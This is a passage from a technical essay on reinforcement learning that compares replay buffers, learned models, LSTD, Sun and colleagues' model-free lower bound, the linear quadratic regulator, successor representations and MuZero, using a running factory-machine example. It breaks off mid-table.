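The estimate also depends on which actions the data contains. Suppose we want to evaluate a policy that repairs a worn machine half the time. In the ten-day record, the agent ran a worn machine twice and repaired it once, so batch TD(0) gives running a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. PSEC-TD(0), from *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), corrects this by multiplying each running update by 3/4 and each repair update by 3/2, which gives the two actions equal total weight.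 PSEC-TD(0) had a lower mean squared error than TD(0) on three test tasks.

### The same result with features

A large problem has too many states for a table, so agents often describe a state by a list of features x(s), such as a machine's age and temperature, and estimate its value as a weighted sum w·x(s). Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto published in 1996 and Boyan developed further in 1999, finds the weights for which all the TD(0) updates over the data add up to zero. Let each row of the matrix X hold the features of a visited state, let X′ hold those of the next states, and let r be the list of rewards. The condition is then

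Xᵀ(X − γX′)w = Xᵀr

For the eight episodes, with one feature per state, this gives two equations:

V(A) − V(B) = 0

8V(B) = 6

The coefficients are counts. The observer saw A once, followed by B, and saw B eight times, with a total reward of 6. Dividing by the number of visits to each state gives the maximum-likelihood model, so LSTD solves that model in this case, even though people describe it as a method for learning values. It needs only one pass through the data, and replaying the episodes would not improve its answer.

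Parr and colleagues showed in 2008 that the connection holds for any set of features. Suppose an agent fits a linear model by least squares, using F = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX′ to predict the next features and q = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr to predict the reward. The weights consistent with this model satisfy w = q + γFw. Multiplying both sides by XᵀX gives XᵀXw = Xᵀr + γXᵀX′w, which is the LSTD equation rearranged. Building the linear model and solving it fully therefore gives the same values as LSTD.

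Vanseijen and Sutton connected this to replay by showing that replaying the data exhaustively through linear TD(λ), a version of TD that mixes targets spanning different numbers of steps, gives the same result as one pass of the corresponding LSTD method. They also proved that a model-based evaluation method produces exactly the same sequence of value functions as a model-free method with replay, so the two agents would agree at every stage of learning.

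These linear results are about predicting the value of a fixed policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the results don't extend straightforwardly to neural networks or to choosing actions. Using a table avoids the problem with choosing actions, as the factory example shows, but DQN uses a neural network, so none of these proofs covers it.

### Where a buffer and a model differ

A simpler argument covers a wider class of agents. If a model reproduces every observed transition perfectly, and the agent queries it only at state-action pairs from its own history, the resulting updates are the same as those from replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that an *imperfect* model used in this way should not be expected to outperform the replay buffer. They tested this in a small maze. As the number of updates per real step grew, a replay agent and a Dyna-Q agent with neural-network models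 improved by similar amounts.

A learned model can do more than a buffer when the agent queries it about state-action pairs that the buffer doesn't contain. On day 5 of the factory record, the agent had not yet repaired anything, so its buffer had no row showing what a repair does. A neural network or another model that generalizes could at least give an estimate. The buffer is also limited at states it does contain. If the agent's policy has changed since it stored a transition, a model can predict the outcome of the action the agent would choose now, but the buffer returns only the outcome of the action it took then. *Organizing Experience* (Pan, Zaheer and colleagues, 2018) lists this as an advantage of Dyna over replay.

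Models also let an agent search ahead from its current state, which in a complex environment will rarely be in the buffer. In a grid of four connected rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent use a learned model only to search a few steps ahead before each action. The agent reached the goal in fewer steps when it searched deeper. Model errors do less harm in this kind of search because the agent does not learn from imagined transitions. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent goes there and collects data that correct the model.

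When outcomes are random, the comparison depends on the type of model. Dyna-Q's table stores only the last outcome for each pair, so after ten days it predicts that running a good machine always wears it down and running a worn one always breaks it. Planning with this table gives values of about 14.4, 10.6 and 5.6, while the true values are 20, 15 and 10. The buffer keeps all four outcomes for running a good machine, so replay gives values closer to the true ones. A table of counts would match the buffer. A model that outputs the average next state has a different problem, because the average of several states may not be a possible state.

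The third difference is in finding predecessors, the states that lead into a given state. When the value of a state changes, its predecessors are often the most useful states to update next. An agent can search a buffer for transitions that end in "good", but if states are continuous measurements, the buffer will rarely contain several transitions that end in exactly the same state. A model trained to run backwards can generate predecessors for any state.

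Planning backwards may also limit the damage from a bad model. Forward planning updates the value of a real state using an imagined outcome, which can spoil a value the agent will need. Backward planning updates the value of an imagined state, so a mistake may not matter if that state doesn't exist. In the four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that backward planning learned faster than forward planning, both with fixed outcomes and when each step had a 20% chance of a random move. With fixed outcomes, backward planning kept up with replay at first but did slightly worse later, while forward planning took 2,000 episodes to catch up with replay. One likely reason backward planning fell behind is that a state's probable predecessors depend on the agent's policy, which keeps changing.

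Drawing states from a buffer and their outcomes from a model can also make learning diverge. In an example by van Hasselt and colleagues, an agent estimates the values of two states, numbered 1 and 2, as w times the state's number. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. Suppose each state leads to either one with probability ½, and γ is 0.99. The average target is then 0.99 × 1.5w = 1.485w. An update at state 1 moves its value from w towards 1.485w, so w grows. An update at state 2 moves its value from 2w towards 1.485w, so w shrinks. If the agent updates both states equally often, w shrinks overall. If more than about 68% of the updates are at state 1, w grows without limit, even though the model is exact.

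Replaying whole episodes uniformly avoids this, because the states and the outcomes come from the same record. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that linear TD is stable in that case. The guarantee does not cover prioritized replay, in which the agent draws some transitions more often than others.

Pan and colleagues built a model that is partly a buffer. It keeps a selection of real transitions. To predict the result of an action in a given state, it weights the stored transitions for that action by how similar their starting states are to the given one. It then predicts a next state close to those in the heavily weighted transitions. It can also generate predecessor states from the same transitions by basing the weights on the next state instead. A Dyna agent with this model learned better than replay agents in continuous environments, and the gap grew in larger environments with random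 outcomes.

### Atari with 100,000 interactions

In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues trained SimPLe on 26 Atari games with 102,400 interactions per game, about two hours of play. A large neural network learned to predict the screen, and SimPLe's policy learned only from the network's predictions. SimPLe was much more data-efficient than Rainbow DQN, a replay agent that combines DQN with several later improvements. Van Hasselt and colleagues found this surprising, given their argument that an imperfect model should not train a policy better than real data does.

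They suspected that Rainbow's settings were the problem, since its designers had tuned it for 50 million interactions. They gave Rainbow 100,000 interactions per game and had it replay 32 transitions after every step instead of every fourth. It also began replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, used a smaller network, and computed its targets from 20 steps of rewards instead of three. In total it replayed 3.2 million transitions per game, while SimPLe used 15.2 million samples from its model.

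The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. The paper reports that Rainbow won 17 of the 26 games, although its listed scores show 16 wins. SimPLe has the higher mean, however. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the listed scores average about 36% for SimPLe and 29% for Rainbow. Most of that difference comes from a single game, Krull.

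I think the experiment is good evidence that the earlier comparison underestimated replay, but weaker evidence that a buffer is better than a model, because the two agents differed in much more than the source of their transitions. Replaying more often did help. Rainbow performed worse when it updated only every fourth step, even if it drew four times as many transitions per update.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of human performance on the same benchmark, now known as Atari 100k, with one model for all 26 games. Much of the recent work on the benchmark improves "world models", learned models in which an agent can train. For example, *From Observations to Events* (2026) adds event detection to two world-model agents, DreamerV3 and Simulus. These papers mainly compare world-model agents with each other, so they don't show how well an equally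 modern replay agent would score.

World models can also require a lot of compute. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that, on a single graphics card, reproducing DreamerV3 takes about four hours per game and reproducing DIAMOND takes about six days. The paper also trains new policies entirely inside the finished world models. These policies can try their own actions there, which a buffer of old transitions would not allow.

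Replay is still the dominant approach in reinforcement learning overall, according to Vernade and colleagues. In their August 2026 survey, they write that the distinction between model-based and model-free methods is "not always sharp", because a replay buffer can be seen as a model made of data. Their example is an agent that learns to make a simulated robot run. After each step, the agent draws 256 transitions from a buffer of up to 100,000. They call it model-free, but in the generic algorithm it is purely model-based if the buffer counts as a model.

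One could try to keep the usual labels by requiring a model to predict the outcomes of actions the agent has never tried in a given state. DQN and the robot's learner would then be model-free, but so would Dyna-Q, because its table has no entries for untried actions. A weaker requirement, that the agent can look up the outcome of any action it has tried in a given state, would keep Dyna-Q model-based, but a buffer sorted by state and action would also meet it.

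## Defining model-free by what the algorithm can see of the state

An agent whose states are camera images will probably never see the same state twice. Neither a transition table nor a Q-table would fit in its memory, so it uses function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that also gives estimates for states the agent has never visited. The amount the agent stores then depends little on the number of states. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, rejected the memory limit of o(S²A) for this reason, writing that it "provides little insight for algorithms employing function approximation". They needed another definition to prove that on some problems every model-free algorithm needs far more data than a model-based one.

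Their definition limits what the algorithm can observe. It starts from a class G of functions, each of which gives a number for every state and action. G can contain candidate Q-functions, candidate policies or both. The G-profile of a state x is the list of all these numbers:

Φ(x) = [g(x, a)] for every function g in G and every action a

An algorithm is model-free using G if it has access to states only through their profiles. It still knows its own actions and rewards.

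For example, suppose the factory machine can break down in two ways, with a snapped belt or a seized bearing, and G contains two candidate Q-functions. One gives 8 for running a broken machine and 10 for repairing it, whatever the fault, and the other gives 4 and 5. Both breakdowns then have the profile (8, 10, 4, 5), so the agent cannot tell them apart. If one of the candidates is the true optimal Q-function, this does not harm the agent's choice of action, because the best action is the same for both faults. It can still slow down learning, because the agent learns only that the machine broke and not which part was weak.

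### Which algorithms the definition covers

OLIVE, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2017, is the main algorithm that Sun and colleagues had in mind. It keeps a set of candidate Q-functions. In each round it follows the best actions of the candidate that predicts the highest return from the start. If the actual return is close to the prediction, OLIVE stops. Otherwise it finds a time step at which the predictions fail and discards every candidate with a large average Bellman error there. This error is the average difference between Q(x, a) and the reward plus the Q-value of the next state and action. The profiles contain all these Q-values, so OLIVE never needs the states themselves.

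Policy gradient methods also fit this definition, although they require derivatives, because they adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that increases the expected return. If the policy's preferences come from a function Q(x, a | θ), G contains that function for every value of θ. The algorithm can look up the Q-value with one parameter raised by 0.001 and then lowered by 0.001, and divide the difference by 0.002. This approximates the derivative without access to x, and smaller steps make the approximation as close as needed.

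The same argument applies to DQN, whose updates use only Q-values and their derivatives. It would learn the same way if its replay buffer stored profiles instead of screens. DQN is therefore model-free under this definition regardless of the buffer's size, whereas its classification under the memory definition could depend on that size.

Optimistic Q-learning (the version with an exploration bonus) and Delayed Q-learning count visits to individual states. They can do this using only the profile because they are tabular algorithms, for which G normally contains every possible Q-function. One of these functions gives 1 for a good machine and 0 for any other, and two more do the same for worn and broken. The values of these three functions identify the state, so the profile distinguishes every state in a tabular problem. R-MAX and Dyna-Q are then model-free too, as is any other tabular algorithm.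 Sun and colleagues accept this and call their definition "uninteresting in the tabular setting".

### A lock that shows which digits are wrong

The proof uses factored MDPs, like the earlier environment whose states were four-digit codes. The returns lie between 0 and 1. For every horizon H, Sun and colleagues construct a family of at most 2ᴴ environments with two properties:

- A model-based algorithm that knows the family finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of trajectories (complete episodes) that is polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
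- Take any model-free algorithm whose G contains exactly the optimal Q-functions and policies of the family. If it uses only o(2ᴴ) trajectories, there is an environment in the family on which, with probability at least 1/3, its policy is more than ½ below the best.

Each environment works like a combination lock. A state consists of the time step and d variables, each of which can be −1, 0, 1 or 2. All variables start at 0, and the agent has two actions, −1 and +1. Its first action becomes the value of the first variable, its second action the value of the second, and so on. After d actions, the state records everything the agent did, and the environment compares this record with a secret sequence p. Variables that match p keep their values, and the others change to 2. The agent receives a reward of 1 if no variable in the final state is 2, and 0 otherwise. Counting the start and the final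 check, the horizon is H = d + 2.

For two variables and the secret (−1, −1), there are four possible trajectories:

| Actions | Final state | Reward | Profile of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | all ones |
| −1, +1 | (−1, 2) | 0 | all zeros |
| +1, −1 | (2, −1) | 0 | all zeros |
| +1, +1 | (2, 2) | 0 | all zeros |

A learner that knows the family and sees the final state needs only one trajectory. If it plays +1, −1 and ends in (2, −1), its first action was wrong and its second was right. Since there are only two actions, the secret must be (−1, −1).

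A model-free learner has 2ᵈ candidate Q-functions, one for each possible secret. In a final state they all equal the reward, so the profile is a list of ones or a list of zeros. Earlier in the episode, the Q-function for a secret p′ is 1 if the next action continues p′ and 0 otherwise. These earlier profiles depend only on the agent's past actions, which it already knows, so they give no information about the true secret. A failed trajectory therefore rules out only one sequence. With 30 variables there are about 1.07 billion sequences, and an agent that tries them in random order needs about 537 million trajectories on average.

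To prove this, Sun and colleagues construct a second family in which a single mistake changes all the variables to 2. Even an agent that sees the full state learns only whether its sequence was right, so it needs on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories. The profiles and rewards are the same in both families, so a model-free algorithm must behave identically in both and needs just as many trajectories in the original one. This holds whatever the algorithm knows beforehand. Even with a full description of all 2ᵈ environments, it would have to try the sequences one at a time.

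### Eliminating models instead of Q-functions

The model-based algorithm in the same paper closely resembles OLIVE, but its candidates are models. In each round it picks the model that predicts the highest return, follows that model's optimal policy, and stops if the prediction was about right. Otherwise it discards every model whose predicted rewards and next states differ detectably from the observed ones.

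On the lock, suppose both algorithms start with the candidate for a wrong sequence p′. They play p′ and receive no reward. Only the Q-function for p′ predicted a reward after those actions, so OLIVE discards only that one. But each model predicts a different pattern of 2s in the final state, so once the model-based algorithm sees the actual pattern, it can discard every model except the true one.

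Sun and colleagues express this difference through the witness rank, which comes from a table with one row and one column for each model. Each entry measures how badly the column's model predicts what happens in the situations reached by the optimal policy for the row's model. The rank of the table is roughly the number of policies the agent has to run to expose every wrong model. The corresponding number for OLIVE, the Bellman rank, is the rank of a table of average Bellman errors. The witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank, because its full definition allows any table whose entries lie between the two kinds of error. On the lock with 30 variables, the Bellman rank is 2³⁰ − 1, and the witness rank is at most 240 with the tests the paper uses for factored MDPs.

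The general guarantee for factored MDPs is much weaker than the one trajectory that the lock requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

d²L³HA² / ε²

trajectories, where A is the number of actions and L is the number of transition probabilities in the factored model. With 30 variables L is at most 30,720, compared with about 10³⁸ for an unfactored table. The guarantee is nevertheless about 3 × 10¹⁸ trajectories even for ε = 1, far more than it would take to try every sequence. It falls below 2ᵈ only from about 73 variables. The algorithm also has no known efficient implementation, because in each round it has to search all the remaining models for the one with the highest predicted return.

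### How much depends on the choice of G

The model-based learner starts with a stronger assumption. Its class must contain the true model, whereas a value-based learner needs only the true optimal Q-function in its class. Anyone who has the true model can compute the optimal Q-function from it, but not the reverse. For an agent with a camera, a class that contains the true model must be able to predict the next image, including any irrelevant background, and a Q-function only has to score the actions. (Models that predict only what matters for values are the subject of the next section.)

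Sun and colleagues acknowledge that OLIVE can have the better guarantee when an environment needs many more candidate models than candidate Q-functions. Their algorithm's data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, while OLIVE's grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions, which is never larger. This makes no difference on the lock, where there are as many Q-functions as models.

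A more serious limitation is that the exponential gap disappears if G contains a few more functions per candidate. Sun and colleagues show this by adding environments with other rewards, such as a reward of 1 if the third variable is not 2 and 0 if it is. There are three such rewards for each variable, one for each value it can have at the end. In a final state the Q-functions equal these rewards, so the profile reveals every variable, and a model-free learner can work out the secret from one trajectory. With 30 variables, G becomes 91 times larger, but its logarithm to base 2 only rises from 30 to about 36.5.

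The paper defends the smaller G as the natural choice for a lower bound because it is the smallest class certain to contain the optimal Q-function and policy of every environment in the family. In practice, function classes are usually much richer. If G contains every linear function of an image's pixels, it includes a function that returns the brightness of each pixel, so the profile reveals the whole image. Any algorithm that learns from those images is then model-free using G, including SimPLe, the Atari agent that trains inside a learned model. Large neural networks can usually represent such functions too, so the theorem is weak evidence that DQN has an exponential disadvantage. DQN may still make poor use of the information in the profile, but the definition concerns only what information an algorithm can access.

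The definition also leaves out some algorithms that most researchers would call model-free. Sun and colleagues mention methods from 2018 that estimate how often a policy visits each state and action. These methods do not estimate transition probabilities, but they need information about states that Q-values and policies may not provide, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. However, none of them addresses exploration, which is what makes the lock difficult.

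### What an agent can learn from features

Sutton and Barto's textbook contains a closely related argument in section 11.6. Their learner sees only a list of features for each state, along with actions and rewards. They call a quantity learnable if unlimited data of this kind would determine it. One of their examples compares two processes without actions:

| State | First process | Second process |
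|---|---|---|
| A | to B, reward 0 | to B or B′ with probability ½ each, reward 0 |
| B | to B with reward −1 or to A with reward 1, probability ½ each | to A, reward 1 |
| B′ | does not exist | to B or B′ with probability ½ each, reward −1 |

B and B′ have the same features, so the learner cannot distinguish them. In both processes it sees an A with reward 0, followed by one or more apparent Bs. The last of these has a reward of 1, and any before it have a reward of −1. A run of k Bs has probability 2⁻ᵏ in both processes, so the learner cannot tell from any amount of data which process produced it.

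The two processes still differ in their mean squared Bellman error, the average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If all estimates are zero, the first process has no error, since the rewards of −1 and 1 after B cancel out. In the second process, the expected reward is 1 in B and −1 in B′. This process spends a third of its time in each state, so its mean squared Bellman error is 2/3.

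The estimates that minimize the error also differ. With γ = 0.8, the error is smallest in the first process when A and B both have a value of 0, and in the second when A has a value of about −0.33 and the two B states have a value of 0.16. A learner that sees only features therefore cannot find the estimates that minimize this error, but one that saw the states could. OLIVE avoids the problem because it averages the errors without squaring them, so the errors of 1 and −1 cancel in the second process too.

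Sun and colleagues note that their definition includes this restriction as a special case. If G contains all linear functions of the features, the profile reveals only the features. However, a restricted learner on the lock finds the answer after enough attempts, whereas here it never can.

### When the Q-function is harder to represent than the model

The lock's Q-functions are very simple, since each one only checks whether the actions so far match a particular sequence. The exponential gap there comes from what the algorithm can see, not from the functions' complexity. In other environments, the optimal Q-function is far more complicated than the model, so a value-based learner needs a larger function class to satisfy realizability, and larger classes generally require more data.

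*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes an early example from Dong and colleagues (2020). The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The graph of the transition function has only a few straight pieces, but approximating the optimal Q-function requires exponentially many.

Counting straight pieces does not work for every function, so Zhu and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute it. They count a function as simple if it is in the class AC⁰, which means that circuits of a fixed depth can compute it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length.

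In Zhu and colleagues' introductory example, the state is a string of n bits, an action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all bits are 0. The agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one step but can never reach it from 0111, because flipping two bits cannot change an odd number of ones to an even number. The transitions and rewards are in AC⁰. The value of a state is positive only if its number of ones is even, and a 1984 theorem shows that AC⁰ circuits cannot check whether that number is even. The best policy, flipping the first 1 and the last 1, is still easy to state. Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of separation between model and Q-function for a broader family, the majority MDPs, in which the agent edits a string one bit at a time.

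Feng and Zhong (2023) object in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that this gap is small. The Q-functions of majority MDPs need only one more type of gate, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute these functions. Feng and Zhong construct environments with larger gaps.

One of these contains a logical formula with n variables. At the first step the agent can give up, for which it later receives 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables to true or false one by one and receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Checking a finished assignment is easy, so the model is in AC⁰. But the right first action depends on whether any assignment makes the formula true. Deciding this is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and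 most computer scientists believe none exists.

In another environment, the state describes a circuit, and the agent chooses which gate to evaluate next. It earns a reward if the circuit's output is 1. A good policy is simple, since the agent can evaluate any gate whose inputs it already knows. But the value of the starting state depends on the output of the whole circuit. Computing that output is P-complete, which means it takes polynomial time but probably cannot be sped up much by the kind of parallel computation neural networks use.

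| Environment | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping pairs of bits | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | outside AC⁰ |
| Logical formula | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit evaluation | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |

Feng and Zhong conclude that models may generally be the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then values. But a model-based agent still has to plan. In the environment with the formula, it can store the model in a small circuit, but it has to solve the same NP-complete problem to choose its first action. A small model can reduce the data an agent needs without giving it a fast way to choose good actions.

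Other environments have the opposite order. If a factory camera points at a window, an accurate model of its images has to predict the weather, while the best policy depends only on the machine. Which order is typical is an open question. Zhu and colleagues ask what would happen in a randomly chosen MDP but don't answer it.

They do offer some evidence from five simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the reward and the optimal Q-value along a trained agent's path. In every task, the relative error was much larger for Q-values. Two features probably exaggerate the gap. A simulated robot's next state is usually close to its current one, so a network can reduce its relative error by copying the input. The "optimal" Q-values were estimates from a learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and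 may contain irregularities that the true function lacks.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, both the model and the value function have simple forms. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the agent chooses an input u. The next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where A and B are unknown matrices. The agent's cost is quadratic in x and u. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares how much data different methods need on this problem.

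They first considered a fixed policy u = Kx, which makes the next state Lx plus noise, with L = A + BK. The value function is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, and the task is to estimate the matrix of weights, P. The model-based method estimates L by least squares and then solves

P = LᵀPL + M

where M is the known matrix of costs under the policy. The model-free method is LSTD from the previous section, with the products xᵢxⱼ as its features.

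After a long run of T steps, LSTD always has a larger expected squared error than the model-based method. On a family of simple systems with n state variables, its error is at least of order n³/T, compared with n²/T for the model-based method. With 100 state variables, LSTD therefore needs about 100 times as much data to reach the same error on these systems, ignoring constants. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can improve on n²/T for this family by more than a constant factor.

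This is consistent with the result by Parr and colleagues that LSTD gives the same values as a linear model of the features, because the model-based method uses a different model. With 100 state variables there are 5,050 distinct products, and a linear model that predicts all of them from each other has about 25.5 million coefficients, while L has only 10,000. The model-based method does better because it uses the fact that all the products come from the same 100 numbers.

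The G-profile does not explain this gap. If G contains all quadratic functions of the state, the profile determines every product xᵢxⱼ, and therefore the state except for its overall sign. An algorithm limited to profiles has nearly all the information and could in principle do better than LSTD. Sun and colleagues point out that the comparison covers a particular model-free algorithm and does not give a lower bound for all of them.

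Tu and Recht also compared methods for finding a good policy. The model-based method applies random inputs, estimates A and B, and computes the best policy for the estimates. The model-free method is a policy gradient method that adds noise to its inputs and adjusts K according to the costs that follow. On a simple family of systems, policy gradient needed more data by several factors of the state and input dimensions, even with the usual techniques for making its gradient estimates less noisy. In these systems, the cost does not depend on the inputs, and the inputs can completely cancel the predictable part of the next state. Tu and Recht chose them because policy gradient is certain to converge to the best policy on them, so its disadvantage does not come from getting stuck at a worse one.

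## Models that predict only part of the environment

Some agents store more than a value function but less than a full model of the environment. Some of these keep a table of which states the agent will visit, but not the rewards it will receive there. Others learn a model that predicts rewards and values but not the next image.

### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should generalize between states that have similar successors, and showed how temporal-difference learning can find a suitable description of each state. The resulting table is the successor representation. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ from s under a given policy, with later visits discounted by γ per step. Let P be the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities, r the list of its expected rewards,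 and I the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = Mr, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹

Under "always run", the factory machine is a chain that goes from good to worn to broken. With γ = 0.8, M is

| Start | Good days | Worn days | Broken days |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| worn | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| broken | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 5. The rewards are 6, 4 and 0, so a good machine is worth 1.67 × 6 + 1.11 × 4 = 14.44, the value that the Bellman equation gave in the first section. (Some authors, including those of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), start counting at the next state, which gives P(I − γP)⁻¹ instead.)

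If the owner starts charging 3 a day for the floor space of a broken machine, the agent changes one entry of r and multiplies again. The three values fall from 14.44, 6.67 and 0 to 7.78, −3.33 and −15. The agent can calculate the new values without seeing a broken machine.

Now suppose that there is no fee, but a stronger belt keeps worn machines from ever breaking. The true values of a good and a worn machine under "always run" rise to 23.33 and 20. The old M still gives 14.44 and 6.67, because, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains, it already includes the consequences of actions. The agent has to relearn the table from experience, with an update much like the one in Q-learning:

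M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. With α = 0.5, the value of a worn machine is 8 after one more worn day and 15.4 after ten. The value of a good machine stays at 14.44 until the agent next works with one. A planner would get both new values at once by changing two probabilities. Psychologists compare the same two kinds of change in experiments on people.

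An agent can still recover the old transition probabilities from the table. Lehnert and Littman (2019) point out in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that M is invertible, so P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. An agent that knew about the new belt could extract P, correct it and compute a new M. It would then be planning with a model in the ordinary sense.

After a change of reward, Mr still gives the value of the old policy, not the best one. To compare actions, the agent needs a larger table with a row for every pair of state and first action. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, a study of navigation, uses such a table in a simulated agent. The table allows one round of policy improvement, which may not be enough. Suppose the cost of repairing a broken machine rises from 6 to 13. If the agent always runs the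 machine afterwards, the repair is worth −13 + 0.8 × 14.44 = −1.44, so the agent leaves the machine broken. By the same calculation, it starts repairing worn machines. A good machine is then worth 20, and repairing a broken one is worth −13 + 16 = 3. A planner finds this in its next round of policy iteration, but the agent with the table first has to learn M for its new policy.

### Successor features

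A table with a column for every state is impractical for camera images. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea to continuous states and function approximation. The reward at each step is φ·w, a weighted sum of a short list of features φ. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of the features after taking action a in state s and then following a policy. The Q-value is ψ(s, a)·w, so new weights give new Q-values immediately.

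The paper's other contribution, generalized policy improvement, lets the agent combine several stored policies. For the factory, let one feature count repairs of worn machines and let the other be all remaining income, net of other costs. Suppose the agent has stored these totals for a good start:

| Policy | Other income | Repairs of worn machines | Value at 1 per repair | Value at 6 per repair |
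|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 14.44 | 0 | 14.44 | 14.44 |
| Run when good, otherwise repair | 21.43 | 1.43 | 20 | 12.86 |

When the price of repairing a worn machine rises from 1 to 6, the agent computes each action's Q-value under both stored policies and takes the action with the highest value. It runs a worn machine (7.43, from the second policy) and repairs a broken one (5.56, from the first). Neither stored policy does both. The agent earns 18.28 when the machine starts in good condition, which is the best possible at the new prices.

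The agent won't always find the best policy this way, but *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) cites a theorem that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. The method assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features and that the transitions have not changed.

Lehnert and Littman ask what a compressed description of states must preserve. In their example, an agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid and earns 1 whenever it enters the right column. The row does not affect the rewards, so the nine cells can be reduced to three states, one per column. From the left column, the actions right, down, right produce the rewards 0, 0, 1 in both the full grid and the three-state version. Lehnert and Littman call a description reward-predictive if it preserves the expected rewards after every sequence of actions, and value-predictive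 if it preserves the values of one particular policy. They associate reward-predictive descriptions with model-based learning and value-predictive descriptions with model-free learning.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a compressed model with neural networks. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched ahead using the actual rules of Go, chess and shogi. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

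- The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state s⁰, a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function gives action probabilities and a value for a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from its replay buffer, encodes the first position and applies g for K = 5 steps, using the actions it really took. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce

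Σₖ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed one, u. In Atari, the value target z is the discounted sum of the next n observed rewards plus a search-based estimate of what follows. In board games it is the final result. The policy target π is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

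No term in MuZero's loss compares the hidden state with a real state or image. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the transition function therefore has no target of its own. MuZero also searches without the game's rules. It checks for legal moves only in the current, real position. Its search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should have learned to keep predicting the same value.

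The search builds a tree of hidden states, starting from the current one. Each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P is the predicted action probability, N(s, a) counts earlier visits to the action, N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions, and c is about 1.25 for small searches. Suppose one action has Q = 0.5, P = 0.7 and eight visits, while another has Q = 0.6, P = 0.3 and one visit. Their scores are 0.79 and 1.16, so the search tries the second. When a simulation reaches an action that the tree doesn't yet contain, MuZero calls the dynamics function once, adds the new hidden state, and uses its predicted value to update the averages along the path. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari, then chooses a real action according to the visit counts.

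These methods set records in 2019 and 2020. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of human performance, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's training doesn't require its hidden states to resemble the real ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of what such a model does have to get right. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator computes

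(𝒯_π v)(s) = expected value of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

with a drawn from the policy and s′ from the model. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if their operators give the same result for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

One of the paper's examples has three states. As a factory machine, it could be working, stopped by a snapped belt, or stopped by a seized bearing. Either fault takes a day to repair, and the owner earns 1 for each day that ends with the machine working. Here are the true probabilities for a working machine, along with a wrong model:

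| | Still working | Snapped belt | Seized bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
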